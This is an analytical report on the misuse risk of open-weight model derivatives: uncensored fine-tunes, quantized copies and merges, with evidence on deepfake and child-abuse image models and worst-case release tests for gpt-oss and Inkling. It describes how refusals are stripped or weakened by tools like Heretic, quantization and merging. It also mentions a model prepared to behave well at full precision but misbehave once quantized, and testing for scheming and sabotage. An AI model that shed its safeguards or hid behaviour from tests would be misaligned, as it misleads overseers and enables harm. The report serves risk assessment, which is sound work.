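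NPR reported that someone in a chat room for Islamic State supporters claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. It also reported that a user on a cybercrime forum who wanted an AI model to make scam calls got a recommendation for Heretic, a tool that removes refusals automatically. NPR does not report that an attack or a fraud followed in either case.

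More evidence of this kind would be hard to find even if the harm were common. No company has a record of what people ask a model they run on their own computers. The victim of a phishing email can't tell whether a person or a model wrote it, let alone which model. The lack of documented cases is therefore only weak evidence that harm is rare. But it isn't evidence that harm is widespread either, and an assessor should not infer the number of crimes from the number of models.

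Murray and colleagues' method for estimating misuse requires four numbers, and none of the surveys supplies any of them. The surveys do show that people who want an uncensored model will have little trouble finding one, which is relevant to estimating how many will attempt misuse. The rest of the estimate still depends on expert judgment.

### Deepfakes and child abuse imagery

The evidence is much stronger for image models. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk from these models considerable, and researchers have since measured how widespread the harmful fine-tunes are.

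*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found 34,439 model variants tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a hub that specialises in image models. Almost every one was made to produce realistic pictures of a named person. Users had downloaded these variants nearly 15 million times since November 2022. The targets ranged from film stars to someone with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. The researchers also hand-labelled more than 15,000 variants of the open model families Stable Diffusion and Flux on Civitai and Hugging Face. About 2,000 were deepfake models, and 96% of those depicted women. The researchers found no sign that anyone depicted had agreed to it.

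Hawkins and colleagues counted models and downloads because they chose not to generate images, for ethical reasons, and could not see what users generate privately. The number of images is therefore unknown, and the share that are sexual is also uncertain. Only 14.5% of the celebrity variants were tagged "sexy", and far fewer had more explicit tags. But Civitai forbids sexual depictions of real people, which gives uploaders a reason to hide what a model is for.

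The study offers rare evidence linking a particular release to a rise in harmful derivatives. Black Forest Labs released Flux in August 2024, and uploads of celebrity variants to Civitai jumped in the same month. By December, 44% of new Flux variants on Civitai were deepfake models. The timing doesn't prove that Flux caused the jump. But the monthly total rose sharply, which suggests that people weren't merely switching from Stable Diffusion to Flux, since that would have left the total about the same.

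Child abuse imagery has the clearest victims. In 2025, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds such material online and works to remove it, identified 8,029 AI-generated images and videos that showed realistic child sexual abuse (*Harm without limits*, 2026). Of these, 3,443 were videos, up from 13 the year before. In the first half of 2026, the IWF found 6,310 images, more than in all of 2025, according to Pandey's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026).

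Derivatives play a large part in the production of AI-generated child sexual abuse material. On one dark web forum that IWF analysts examined in December 2025, users could choose from 202 custom models, some of which reproduce the likenesses of children who are known victims of abuse. Several such models depict one survivor, now in her twenties, and offenders share them for free. IWF calls open-source systems "the tool of choice for offenders" because they run privately and have no moderation. Some forums ban members who use cloud services, fearing that the companies could identify them. Casper and colleagues also describe modified open image models as the most common tools for making this material, but their finding is not independent because they draw partly on earlier work by IWF and on *Deepfakes on Demand*.

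IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* explains that these totals depend on where analysts look and what the public reports. They leave out whatever offenders keep on their own computers or share through encrypted services, so the true number is higher. IWF also does not divide the images by the model that produced them. Some came from closed services, and others may have come from unaltered open models, so an assessor can't attribute all 8,029 to derivatives.

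The hubs' policies seem to make some difference. Hawkins and colleagues found no models for realistic depictions of children on Civitai, which enforces its rule against them much more strictly than its rule about adults. The models that the IWF found were on a dark web forum, where fewer people will come across them.

### From images to text

When a capable open image model was available and there was demand for abusive images, people made tens of thousands of variants and shared them freely, which harmed real people. Anyone assessing a new open image model should expect the same.

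The lesson is weaker for a text model such as Alder, because most harm from text requires further steps after the text is generated. A sexual deepfake is harmful as soon as someone makes and shares it, and in some countries making it is already a crime. With text, somebody has to send the phishing message and somebody else has to believe it, or an attacker has to turn the model's advice into a working attack. Any of these steps may fail, or the attacker may need more help than the model can give.

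Deepfake and uncensored fine-tunes also change their base models in different ways. A deepfake variant of an image model can reproduce one private person's face, which the original couldn't do. Uncensoring a text model mainly stops it from refusing to use knowledge it already had. If Alder has little knowledge of how to break into hospital networks, Alder-Uncensored won't have much more.

Harm from image models is also easier to detect than harm from text models. Analysts can find an abusive image, recognise the victim and often tell that a machine made it, whereas a fraudulent email offers no such evidence. So researchers have documented far more harm from image models, but that doesn't show that image models do far more harm. It would also be wrong to apply a rate of harm from the image figures, such as victims per thousand variants, to text models.

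The closest parallel is sexual role-play about children, where the text itself is the abusive material. Lin and colleagues cite reports that Muah.AI hosted such prompts, and add that the company has begun to remove them while some users look for ways around its rules. An assessor could therefore predict with some confidence that people will use Alder's derivatives for sexual content, some of it illegal, but would need a much wider range to forecast extra break-ins at hospitals.

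### Legitimate uses

People also have good reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse. Security researchers need to study attacks to stop them, and a model that declines every question about malware is little use to them. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told NPR that uncensored models can help with such research and with catching criminals. Samuel Hunter, a scientist at a counterterrorism research centre in Nebraska, suggested that police could use one to simulate terrorist attacks.

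Other professionals run into refusals too. Lin and colleagues found 807 models whose makers advertise unrestricted programming help and 390 whose makers present them as suitable for medical advice or anatomy. Ordinary models may mistake serious questions about medicine or anatomy for dangerous ones. Lin and colleagues also mention voice assistants and document tools among the mostly benign applications on GitHub. Novelists and adults who enjoy erotic fiction have an obvious use for these models, and so do people who want to discuss politics that a government would rather suppress. One of the "unsafe" requests in Sokhansanj's test was for a social media post questioning the Chinese Communist Party's role in the Cultural Revolution.

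As with the crimes, nobody knows how common any of this is. Schwartz and Hunter described what people could do with uncensored models, and the labels on a model's page show only what its maker intended. In a hand-checked sample from Lin and colleagues, 215 of 229 applications were not malicious. This is the best evidence that ordinary uses are more common, at least among programmers who share their code openly, which criminals are less likely to do.

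Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed Heretic, told NPR that AI models are tools, much like search engines, and that criminals will use them as they use other tools. He also objects to a handful of companies deciding what everyone else may ask, and argues that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently. The comparison with search engines is a claim about the baseline, which testers can check for a particular model and a particular crime. The objection about power would stand even if uncensored models did add to crime. It belongs with the benefits of a release, and a survey of repositories can't settle how much weight to give it.

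## What do quantized copies and merges add to the original release?

In the 10a Labs survey, compressed copies of uncensored models outnumber the originals by more than two to one. A compressed copy contains no knowledge that the original lacks, but it can add to the risk because one that runs on a gaming computer is available to many more people than a model that needs a server. Copies also stay in circulation after a hub deletes the original. Merges are much rarer. They can combine one model's skills with another's lack of refusals, which makes it hard to attribute harm to one release.

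### How rounding shrinks a model

A weight stored in 16 bits can have about 65,000 different values, while a weight stored in 4 bits can have only 16. Using the same 16 values for the whole model would cause large errors, so quantization programs divide the weights into small groups, often of 64, and choose 16 values for each group. In a simple version, the program finds the smallest weight in the group (m) and the largest (M), and spaces the values evenly between them:

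step = (M − m) / 15

code = (w − m) / step, rounded to the nearest whole number

restored weight = m + code × step

If a group's weights run from −0.30 to 0.30, the step is 0.04. A weight of 0.13 gets the code 11, which the computer reads back as 0.14. No weight in the group moves by more than half a step, or 0.02. The file stores a 4-bit code for each weight, plus m (the group's lowest weight) and the step once per group. At 16 bits each, those two numbers add 32 bits per group of 64 weights, so a "4-bit" model of this kind takes up 4.5 bits per weight.

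The uncensored model that Venice.ai commissioned, Dolphin-Mistral-24B-Venice-Edition, has 24 billion weights. They take up 48 gigabytes at 16 bits each and 12 gigabytes at 4 bits, or 13.5 with the extra numbers stored for each group of weights. The 4-bit version leaves some memory free on a good gaming card for the text the model is processing.

Even after quantization, the largest models are too big to run on a home computer. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives a minimum of 2 terabytes of GPU memory for the 16-bit version of Inkling, which has 975 billion weights, and 600 gigabytes for the 4-bit version. The 16-bit version needs sixteen of Nvidia's H200 data-centre chips and the 4-bit version needs eight, so quantization halves the hardware that a company or a criminal group would have to rent. Tse and colleagues expect the misuse of the largest open models to come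 mainly from well-resourced actors, because running and fine-tuning them takes a lot of computing power and expertise.

Thinking Machines publishes the 4-bit version of Inkling itself. That copy is part of the release, so even a release-only count should include it.

### How much capability survives

Capability that matters for misuse seems to survive quite well when a model's weights are rounded to 4 bits. García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks*, gave models the source code of real programs and a description of a known flaw in each. The model had to produce an input that crashed the flawed version of the program but not the repaired one. Each model tried each of ten tasks three times.

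| Qwen3.5 model | Bits per weight | Memory for weights | Runs solved, of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 billion weights | 16 | 54 GB | 18 |
| 27 billion weights | 8 | 27 GB | 17 |
| 27 billion weights | 4 | 14 GB | 19 |
| 9 billion weights | 16 | 18 GB | 12 |
| 4 billion weights | 16 | 8 GB | 14 |

A difference of one or two runs could easily be chance. In the team's five comparisons of a quantized model with its 16-bit original, the quantized model solved at most one run fewer. Ten tasks are a small sample, and crashing a program is only one step towards breaking into a network. Still, it is closer to what an attacker does than answering the school-style questions used in most studies of quantization.

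In these studies, quantized copies mostly score close to the original. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested five models on four benchmarks, and the largest drop was 3.1 percentage points. In *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026), a model with 9 billion weights scored 81.3% at 16 bits and 80.0% at 4 bits. Losses are larger for small models on hard problems. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) found that a model with 30 billion weights usually lost less than 4 points on reasoning tests at 4 bits, whereas one with 4 billion weights did much worse on a mathematics competition. At 3 bits, the reasoning losses grew across the models tested.

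Quantization can also make a model less reliable without lowering its final score. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (2026) tested an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by operating other software, at 16 bits and at 4 bits. The overall scores were the same, but the 4-bit agent made more failed calls to the software. The benchmark allowed ten failures per task, and the agent usually recovered. In a real attack on a hospital, the security team might notice the intruder after two or three failures, so a quantized copy could be less useful to an attacker than its score suggests.

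### Does a quantized copy still refuse?

People often check a quantized copy only for the quality of its answers. Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, tested whether that is enough on 51 combinations of six small models and various storage formats. In nine, answer quality held steady or improved while the rate of refusing harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, two 4-bit methods that use sample data to choose the stored values. The number of bits is a poor guide to the effect on refusals, because a common 4-bit version of GGUF, a format popular on home computers, changed refusal rates by less than 3 points in every model.

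Quantization does not always weaken refusals. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three models with their 4-bit copies. In one test, Kaya wrote the first few words of a compliant answer and let the model continue. Qwen2.5-3B then produced harmful content 18.0% of the time at 16 bits and 24.2% at 4 bits. In another test, which used prompts designed to get around refusals, Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of them at 16 bits and 34.8% at 4 bits. The 4-bit copy also refused more harmless requests written in the same style, so it had become more cautious but no better at recognising harm. The third model showed no significant change in either test, and no 8-bit copy showed a significant change after statistical correction.

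Kaya then tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect. Shuffling the rounding errors, or replacing them with random noise, changed refusals by a few points in either direction, but the average change was close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real errors changed behaviour in the opposite direction. The effect therefore depends on the exact errors in a particular copy, so no general correction for "4-bit models" would work, and someone has to compare each copy with its original.

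Both studies used small models, with about 7 billion weights at most, and larger ones may behave differently. The finding also matters less for Alder-Uncensored, which has few refusals left to lose. An attacker who wants a model that rarely refuses will download that one rather than rely on quantization to weaken another model's refusals. The risk is to ordinary users who get a 4-bit Alder from a stranger's account and assume it behaves as the developer's tests describe. Kaya also cites research showing that someone can prepare a model to behave well at full precision and misbehave once quantized, which a test of the 16-bit version would miss.

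### Copies that outlast the original

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* counts 8,164 compressed copies, an average of 2.4 for each original. The average is far higher for popular producers. The 192 originals from the account huihui-ai led to about 1,800 copies, or more than nine each.

The person who removes a model's refusals is usually not the one who compresses it. Only 24% of the accounts that produce uncensored models also repackage them, and three accounts made 52% of all the copies. The largest, mradermacher, runs a partly automated service with a public page for requests. Another belongs to a student who has converted more than 26,000 models of every kind, only 6% of them uncensored. The maker of Alder-Uncensored would therefore not need to know how to quantize it, because someone else would probably make a smaller version if people wanted one.

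Copies make deletion less effective. If Hugging Face removed Alder-Uncensored, its copies would remain under other accounts, in other formats and on other sites such as Ollama's catalogue. Triangle104, the second-largest repackager, has disappeared from Hugging Face along with its 936 copies. 10a Labs reports that other copies of these models remain elsewhere, but does not say how many of the models survived.

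A hub could cut the supply of quantized copies in half by closing the three accounts, but the effect might not last, because anyone who still has an original can quantize it with a single command. To make a model scarce, a hub would have to remove the original and its copies together, and other hubs would have to do the same.

Copies also matter because they make a model easy to install. Among the 1,643 applications that 10a Labs found on GitHub, 43% mention Ollama in their instructions and 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. These figures and the timing of the applications' growth support the company's view that the number of applications tracks ease of installation more closely than the number of uploads. Rising interest in AI applications of every kind may also have contributed to the growth.

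Copies can change how many people are able to run a model and how long it stays available, but an assessor can't simply multiply the risk by the number of copies. Ten compressed versions of Alder-Uncensored do not have ten times as many users as one, since many of them offer the same model in slightly different formats.

### New capability or wider access?

A quantized copy usually has the same abilities as the original or slightly weaker ones, but it can let someone run a more capable model on the same computer. A graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory can hold the two smaller Qwen3.5 models in the table at 16 bits, and the better of these solved 14 of 30 runs. The same card can hold the 27-billion-weight model at 4 bits, which solved 19. The sample is small, but *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* similarly found that a 9-billion-weight model at 4 bits was more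 accurate than a 4-billion-weight model at 16 bits and used less memory.

Quantized copies can raise expected harm without adding capability, because expected harm also depends on how many people can use a model. An assessor who looks only for new capability will miss this increase. In the invented example from earlier, 300 people make two attempts each with Alder's derivatives and succeed 1% of the time, causing 6 break-ins. Suppose only 100 of them have a machine that can run a 16-bit version. Without quantized copies, and with no other way to use the model, the total would be 100 × 2 × 0.01, or 2 break-ins. The quantized copies would account for the other 4.

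That is an upper estimate, because some of the other 200 could rent a server. If 150 of them did, the total without quantized copies would be 250 × 2 × 0.01, or 5, and the copies would add only 1. Renting is not a perfect substitute, since a cloud company may ask for identification or notice abuse. The comparison should also include quantized copies of older models.

Tse and colleagues sort potential users into four groups: ordinary users who run whatever they can download, skilled developers with a single machine, professional teams, and actors with resources similar to a model developer's. An open release reaches all four at once, so they argue that the capability threshold for calling a model dangerous may need to be lower for an open model than for a closed one. For a model of Alder's size, quantization matters most to the first two groups.

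Some developers already mention access when they report marginal risk. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), about an open-weight model from the company Reflection, concludes that Beam adds no material biological-weapons capability to what open models already provide. It bases this partly on a trial that found no gain in the "scale, sophistication, and accessibility" of harmful activity over a comparable open model. A trial can show whether a model makes dangerous work easier for its participants, but an assessor has to estimate separately how many people own a computer that can run the model.

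Wider access may also come fairly soon without a quantized copy. *Open-weight models*, a collection of findings by the research group Epoch AI, includes an August 2025 analysis showing that models that fit on consumer graphics cards matched the performance of the best models of any kind within a year or less. If that still holds, part of what a quantized copy adds is access several months earlier.

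### How merges combine weights

Merges account for 547 (4.4%) of the 12,360 repositories that 10a Labs linked to the removal of safeguards. Hubs hold tens of thousands of other merges that people made for ordinary purposes. An assessor with limited time should look at quantized copies first.

Besides simple weighted averaging, people use task arithmetic, a more flexible method that starts from the original model that both parents came from. It works out how far each parent has moved from the original and adds some share of each movement:

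w(merge) = w(original) + λ₁ · [w(A) − w(original)] + λ₂ · [w(B) − w(original)]

Suppose a weight is 0.20 in Alder, 0.26 in a programming fine-tune and 0.17 in Alder-Uncensored, so the two fine-tunes changed it by +0.06 and −0.03. An even average halves each change and gives 0.215, the same as task arithmetic with both shares set to 0.5. With both shares set to 1, task arithmetic keeps both changes in full and gives 0.23. In practice the changes can interfere with one another, and other methods try to reduce this interference. TIES drops small changes and resolves cases where the fine-tunes move a weight in opposite directions. DARE discards changes at random and enlarges the rest.

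The same arithmetic can strengthen or weaken safety training, as the survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

### Which parent's refusals survive?

In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) made 120 merges from three safety-trained models. They merged each model with either an uncensored fine-tune or a harmless mathematics fine-tune, using four methods and five mixing proportions. They gave every merge 400 harmful requests and counted an answer as harmful only if two automatic judges agreed that it was.

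Before merging, Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 20% of the requests and Llama-3.1-8B to 17%. These figures rose steadily to 61% and 54% as the uncensored share grew. The end point is expected, because adding all of an uncensored fine-tune's weight changes to its original recreates the fine-tune. The steady rise is more informative because it suggests that a merge can lose part of its parent's refusals. The four merging methods gave nearly the same results.

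The mathematics fine-tune did not make these two models more compliant. Their scores improved, though Ma and colleagues attribute most of that to how the judges scored requests for copyrighted text. But Mistral-7B, which had weak safety training, initially gave harmful answers to 48% of the requests, and both fine-tunes raised that figure to between 51% and 65%. A harmless parent can therefore further weaken a model's refusals if they were already weak.

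Merging can also preserve most of a model's refusals. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a small Google model to refuse harmful prompts and another to grade how harmful a prompt was. The first refused 88.0% of a set of adversarial prompts and the second refused 0.8%. Merges of the two in equal proportions refused 81% to 85%. The refusal training had moved the weights four to five times as far as the grading training, so it dominated the merged models. When the team retrained the refusing copy on far less data, its merges refused only 29% to 69%.

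This result comes from a single pair of models with 1 billion weights each, but other work also finds that the outcome depends on the details. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026), merges made by simple averaging refused at most 25% of harmful requests, while task arithmetic reached 50% in the largest model tested. How long the parent models were trained also mattered. People can also merge models in order to make them safer. In *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues made specialist models safer by combining them with safety-trained ones, while keeping them useful.

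An assessor can make a reasonable first guess at how much a merge still refuses by looking at the models it was made from. An uncensored parent is a warning sign, especially if it has a large share in the merge, but the assessor has to test the merge to know.

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) argues that merging a safety-trained model with the same model from before that training adds no new risk. The paper found that scores on a test of hazardous knowledge stayed roughly flat whatever the proportions of the two. The earlier version is already public, so anyone who wants a model without refusals can use it directly. This is a good reason to think the merge adds little to the harm people could do with its two parents. The argument doesn't show how much risk the parents' own release added, and it doesn't cover merges that bring in skills from other models.

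Even those merges may add less than they seem to. Someone who wants an uncensored programming model could merge Alder-Uncensored with a programming fine-tune, or remove the refusals from the programming fine-tune directly. If removing the refusals directly is just as easy, preventing the merge would prevent little harm.

### When a merge has two parents

Suppose two companies fine-tune Alder. One publishes Birch, which is good at programming, and the other publishes Cedar, which is good at network security. A hobbyist merges them, and people use the merge to carry out four hospital break-ins that neither parent alone would have made possible.

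All four incidents count toward Alder's release, minus any that people would have caused with other models, because Birch, Cedar and the merge would not exist without Alder. Counting is harder for the companies behind Birch and Cedar. If Birch had stayed private, there would have been no merge and no break-ins, so Birch's marginal contribution is four incidents. By the same reasoning, Cedar's is also four. The two contributions add up to eight incidents, twice the number that occurred.

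If the hobbyist had instead needed only one capable model to combine with Alder-Uncensored, either Birch or Cedar would have worked. Withholding just one of them would have prevented nothing, because the hobbyist would have used the other. Birch and Cedar would therefore each have a marginal contribution of zero, even though four hospitals would still have suffered break-ins.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, always divides the total exactly. It imagines the models coming out in every possible order, works out how much harm each one adds when it arrives, and takes the average. With two models there are two orders:

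Birch's share = ½ × (harm with Birch alone − harm with neither) + ½ × (harm with both − harm with Cedar alone)

If the merge needs both, this is ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (4 − 0) = 2. If either is enough, it is ½ × (4 − 0) + ½ × (4 − 4) = 2.

| Break-ins (invented) | Neither published | Birch only | Cedar only | Both | Marginal contribution of each | Shapley share of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merge needs both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
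| Either is enough | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

The Shapley shares add up to 4 in both cases, so a compensation fund could use them to charge each company for two break-ins without collecting twice for the same harm or collecting nothing. But the share is the wrong number for deciding whether to publish Birch while Cedar is available. Birch's share is 2 in both cases, although keeping Birch private would prevent four break-ins in one case and none in the other. A regulator who could stop both releases would not need the shares either, since the relevant figure is the harm with both releases minus the harm with neither, which is 4 in each case.

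The harm a release adds also depends on the order of release. If the merge needs both models and Birch is already out, publishing Cedar adds 4 break-ins. Birch's developer had to decide before anyone knew whether a model like Cedar would appear. If the chance of that was one in four, the expected harm from publishing Birch was 4 × 0.25, or 1 break-in.

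## Does a worst-case test before release already cover the derivatives?

A worst-case test largely covers what the derivatives can do on the day of the test. If Alder's developer builds the most dangerous version it can, and that version is hardly more use to a criminal than the models already available, then the weaker versions that hobbyists make should add little too. This is the best argument against a separate ecosystem count, which requires a difficult forecast of what thousands of strangers will do with a model. But the test does not cover what people will get out of the same weights with later methods and tools, or how many people will have a ready-made copy.

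### Why the worst case might be enough

The argument has three premises:

1. No derivative will be more capable of a given harm than the developer's own worst version.
2. That version is barely more capable than the models people can already get.
3. Derivatives that are barely more capable than existing models add little harm.

Suppose again that the worst version of Alder completes 42 of 100 hacking tasks and a similarly altered older model completes 40. Alder-Uncensored might complete 41, its quantized copy 40 and a careless merge 35. If the first premise is true, none of Alder's derivatives can complete more than 42 tasks, so none can beat the older model by more than two. The developer doesn't need to know how many derivatives there will be or who will make them.

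The evidence on derivatives mostly supports the first premise. Quantized copies usually score about the same as the original or slightly lower, and removing a model's refusals gives it no new knowledge. A developer also has training methods, specialist data and computing power that few hobbyists can match. A worst-case test also produces a measurement, whereas an ecosystem count depends on forecasts.

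### The gpt-oss test

OpenAI published a detailed test of this kind when it released gpt-oss in August 2025. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI wanted to know whether attackers could fine-tune the larger model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. It also wanted to know whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. A model with High capability in biology would give novices meaningful extra help in creating known biological threats.

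*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes the attacker OpenAI had in mind as a person or group that has technical skill, can collect specialist data and can spend millions of dollars on computing, but can't build a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI made a version of gpt-oss that almost never refused. It also trained one version to be as good as possible at biology, with access to a web browser, and another to be as good as possible at hacking exercises. It left out self-improvement, the third risk it tracks, because it judged gpt-oss to be well short of the danger level there.

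For biology, the altered gpt-oss was compared with OpenAI's o3, a closed model the company had rated below High, and with three open models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and did worse on the other three. In further tests with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it scored about the same as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 with browsing. It was generally the strongest of the open models, with a clear lead in troubleshooting laboratory procedures. On most tests, though, another open model already did about as well as the unaltered gpt-oss.

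In cybersecurity, every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. The hardest tests used simulated networks, where an attack takes a long chain of steps, and no model completed one without hints. Extra training in hacking raised scores on professional-level exercises only slightly, within the margin of error. OpenAI estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker with plenty of money could make that many attempts on a private copy of some software, but somebody would probably notice them on a live system.

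OpenAI concluded that the release might add a little biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier. Its Safety Advisory Group agreed that even the altered model did not reach the High capability threshold.

METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations, limited to changes OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days. OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR judged that OpenAI had acted on five of the six most urgent and partly addressed the sixth, a request for clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI replied that it had set thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them. Outsiders can therefore see many of the scores but cannot tell how close the worst version came to the limit.

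### The Inkling test

Thinking Machines followed a similar approach with Inkling in July 2026. Besides testing versions with the refusals removed, it gave four outside organisations early access to the model:

- Scale AI looked for general misuse.
- Handshake AI tested how the model treats vulnerable users, including people at risk of suicide.
- FAR.AI tested it on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber tasks.
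- Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage by the model.

None of them found capabilities that would meaningfully raise real-world risk beyond what existing open models allow. Where safeguards were the issue, none found them meaningfully weaker than in existing open models.

Less evidence has been published for Inkling than for gpt-oss. Thinking Machines Lab describes training its variants to comply with harmful requests, but not training them further in virology or hacking. Its test therefore provides substantial evidence about a future Inkling-Uncensored, but less about a version that a specialist has trained for attacks. The model card compares Inkling's general abilities with those of five open and three closed models, but gives no scores for the versions without refusals. It gives only the conclusion that they provided no "material uplift" over other open models, so readers have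 to take the second premise largely on trust.

### Why testing the published model is not enough

Some developers may hope that a careful test of the published model will tell them roughly how bad the worst case is. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, showed that it can badly mislead them. The team, from FAR.AI, measured two things: how many questions a model got right on a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons, and how often it complied with dangerous requests. Multiplying the two gives a rough measure of how much dangerous help the model provides:

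effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate

safety gap = capability without safeguards − capability with safeguards

In Meta's Llama 3 family, accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% for the smallest model, with 1 billion weights, to about 85% for the largest, with 405 billion. Most of the published models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, so their capability scores, which are accuracy multiplied by compliance, stayed below 0.05 whatever their size. Without safeguards, compliance reached as much as 95%. At that rate the smallest model would score 0.52 and the largest 0.81. The gap between scores with and without safeguards grew with model size in both this family and Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

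A developer who tests only the published versions would see little difference between a small model and a large one, even though the large one contains much more knowledge. Removing the safeguards barely changed accuracy, which fits the view that uncensoring exposes a model's knowledge without adding to it.

The measure is crude, since a model that always complies but guesses at random among the four possible answers would score about 0.25. The questions are also harmless, and Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that a model may do worse on dangerous ones. The tests covered only two model families, so the pattern may not hold for every model. These limitations make the exact size of the gap uncertain, but only a very large error would eliminate it.

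A few open models rarely refuse requests, so there is almost no gap between the published version and one with its refusals removed. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI. Testing the published version of such a model already shows what it can do without refusals, but not what further training could add.

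Only developers who run a worst-case test can argue that it covers the derivatives, and few seem to run one. Dombrowski and colleagues reviewed public documents in 2025 and found no sign that Meta or Alibaba had tested their models with the safeguards removed. Meta had reported assessing weapons risks from its Llama models without giving methods or results, and Alibaba had described only a brief check of how often Qwen2.5 complied with harmful requests. Paskov and colleagues at RAND, a policy research organisation, found that only one of 37 recent model families met all four of the practices they proposed, which suggests that the problem has continued.

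### How firm is the ceiling?

Even a good worst-case test shows only how far one team got with its own data, tools and deadline. Someone else may get further, so the result is an upper bound only if the developer tried harder than any outsider will.

It is safe to assume that a worst-case test covers most derivatives. A hobbyist who uncensors a model over a weekend won't outdo a company that used its best training methods on it. The exceptions are derivatives made by organisations with resources of their own. METR notes that it was not asked to consider what would happen if, for example, a biology start-up heavily retrained gpt-oss and then published the new weights, because OpenAI's threat model excluded such a case. The start-up might mean no harm, but anyone could download its model, which might be more capable in biology than the version OpenAI tested.

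OpenAI lists several reasons its test may have fallen short of the worst case. Its training sets were fairly small, and the one for hacking contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. The tools it gave the model were simple. OpenAI had also cut some biology datasets roughly in half before the original training, and someone else could train the model on the missing material. OpenAI's comparison with o4-mini suggests that this might not help much, since o4-mini had no such cut and did no better on biology than its general ability would predict.

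### Later methods and later tools

Published weights do not change, but people keep finding better ways to use them. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, points out that fine-tuning, software tools and better prompts can improve a model after its main training, which makes it hard to predict future results from current tests.

Whether this matters for marginal risk depends on how much each model benefits. Suppose a new training method raises the worst version of Alder from 42 tasks to 60 and the altered older model from 40 to 58. Both are more dangerous, but Alder still adds only two tasks. If the older model reaches only 45, the difference grows to 15, which the test before release would not have shown. That could happen if, for instance, the new method works best on models already good at long chains of reasoning, and Alder is one of them.

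In the gpt-oss study, most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and giving the model a web browser, not from extra biological skill. A developer who tested the same weights without a browser would have underestimated the worst case. In cybersecurity, the browser hardly helped. Most failures there happened because the model managed its time badly, misused its tools or abandoned promising approaches too early, rather than because it lacked knowledge of hacking.

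Better software around a model might correct some of these faults. It could divide an attack into smaller jobs, keep a record of what has worked and restart the model when it stops before finishing. OpenAI cites earlier studies in which systems that delegate tasks to several copies of a model improved performance, but it did not build such a system for its test. It tried several other ways of improving the model's performance, and none added more than four percentage points. The low cyber score was therefore sound for the tools of August 2025, but later tools seem more likely to overturn it than any other result.

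Merges raise a similar problem, because a developer can test only merges with fine-tunes that exist before release. For example, Alder's developer could not have tested the merge of Birch and Cedar, because neither fine-tune existed when Alder came out. The developer might have reached the same level as that merge by training Alder in programming and network security itself, so a thorough test reduces this risk but does not remove it.

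The comparison with other models also goes out of date. SecureBio finished its analysis of gpt-oss before Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out, so its results include neither. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open models took to match closed models' earlier scores. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. An open model found to be weaker than the best closed one may therefore be only a few months behind it.

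### Equal ability, more attackers

The third premise is the weakest because a capability test indicates how likely an attack is to succeed but not how many people will attempt one.

In the hospital example, 300 people using Alder's derivatives cause 6 break-ins a year. Without Alder, people using derivatives of older models would cause 5. Suppose those 5 come from 250 people who, like Alder's users, make two attempts each with a 1% chance of success per attempt. The older models are then as useful to an attacker as Alder, so a worst-case test would find no difference. Alder's derivatives still add one break-in a year, because 50 more people use them.

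Those 50 people might join in because Alder runs on cheaper hardware, or because someone has put an uncensored version in a popular catalogue. OpenAI acknowledges that it treated test scores as the only factor in marginal risk, and that models may also differ in how easy they are to run or fine-tune.

Thinking Machines did consider access. It says that finding a model doesn't advance dangerous capability is "important but not sufficient", and it asked whether Inkling's handling of images and sound, or the ease of customising it, would make harmful abilities easier to use. It concluded that Inkling does not meaningfully broaden access, since models at least as strong in these areas can already be downloaded. That is a fair argument for a model too large for any home computer. It would be less convincing for one the size of Alder, where a small difference in memory or ease of installation could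 determine how many people run it.

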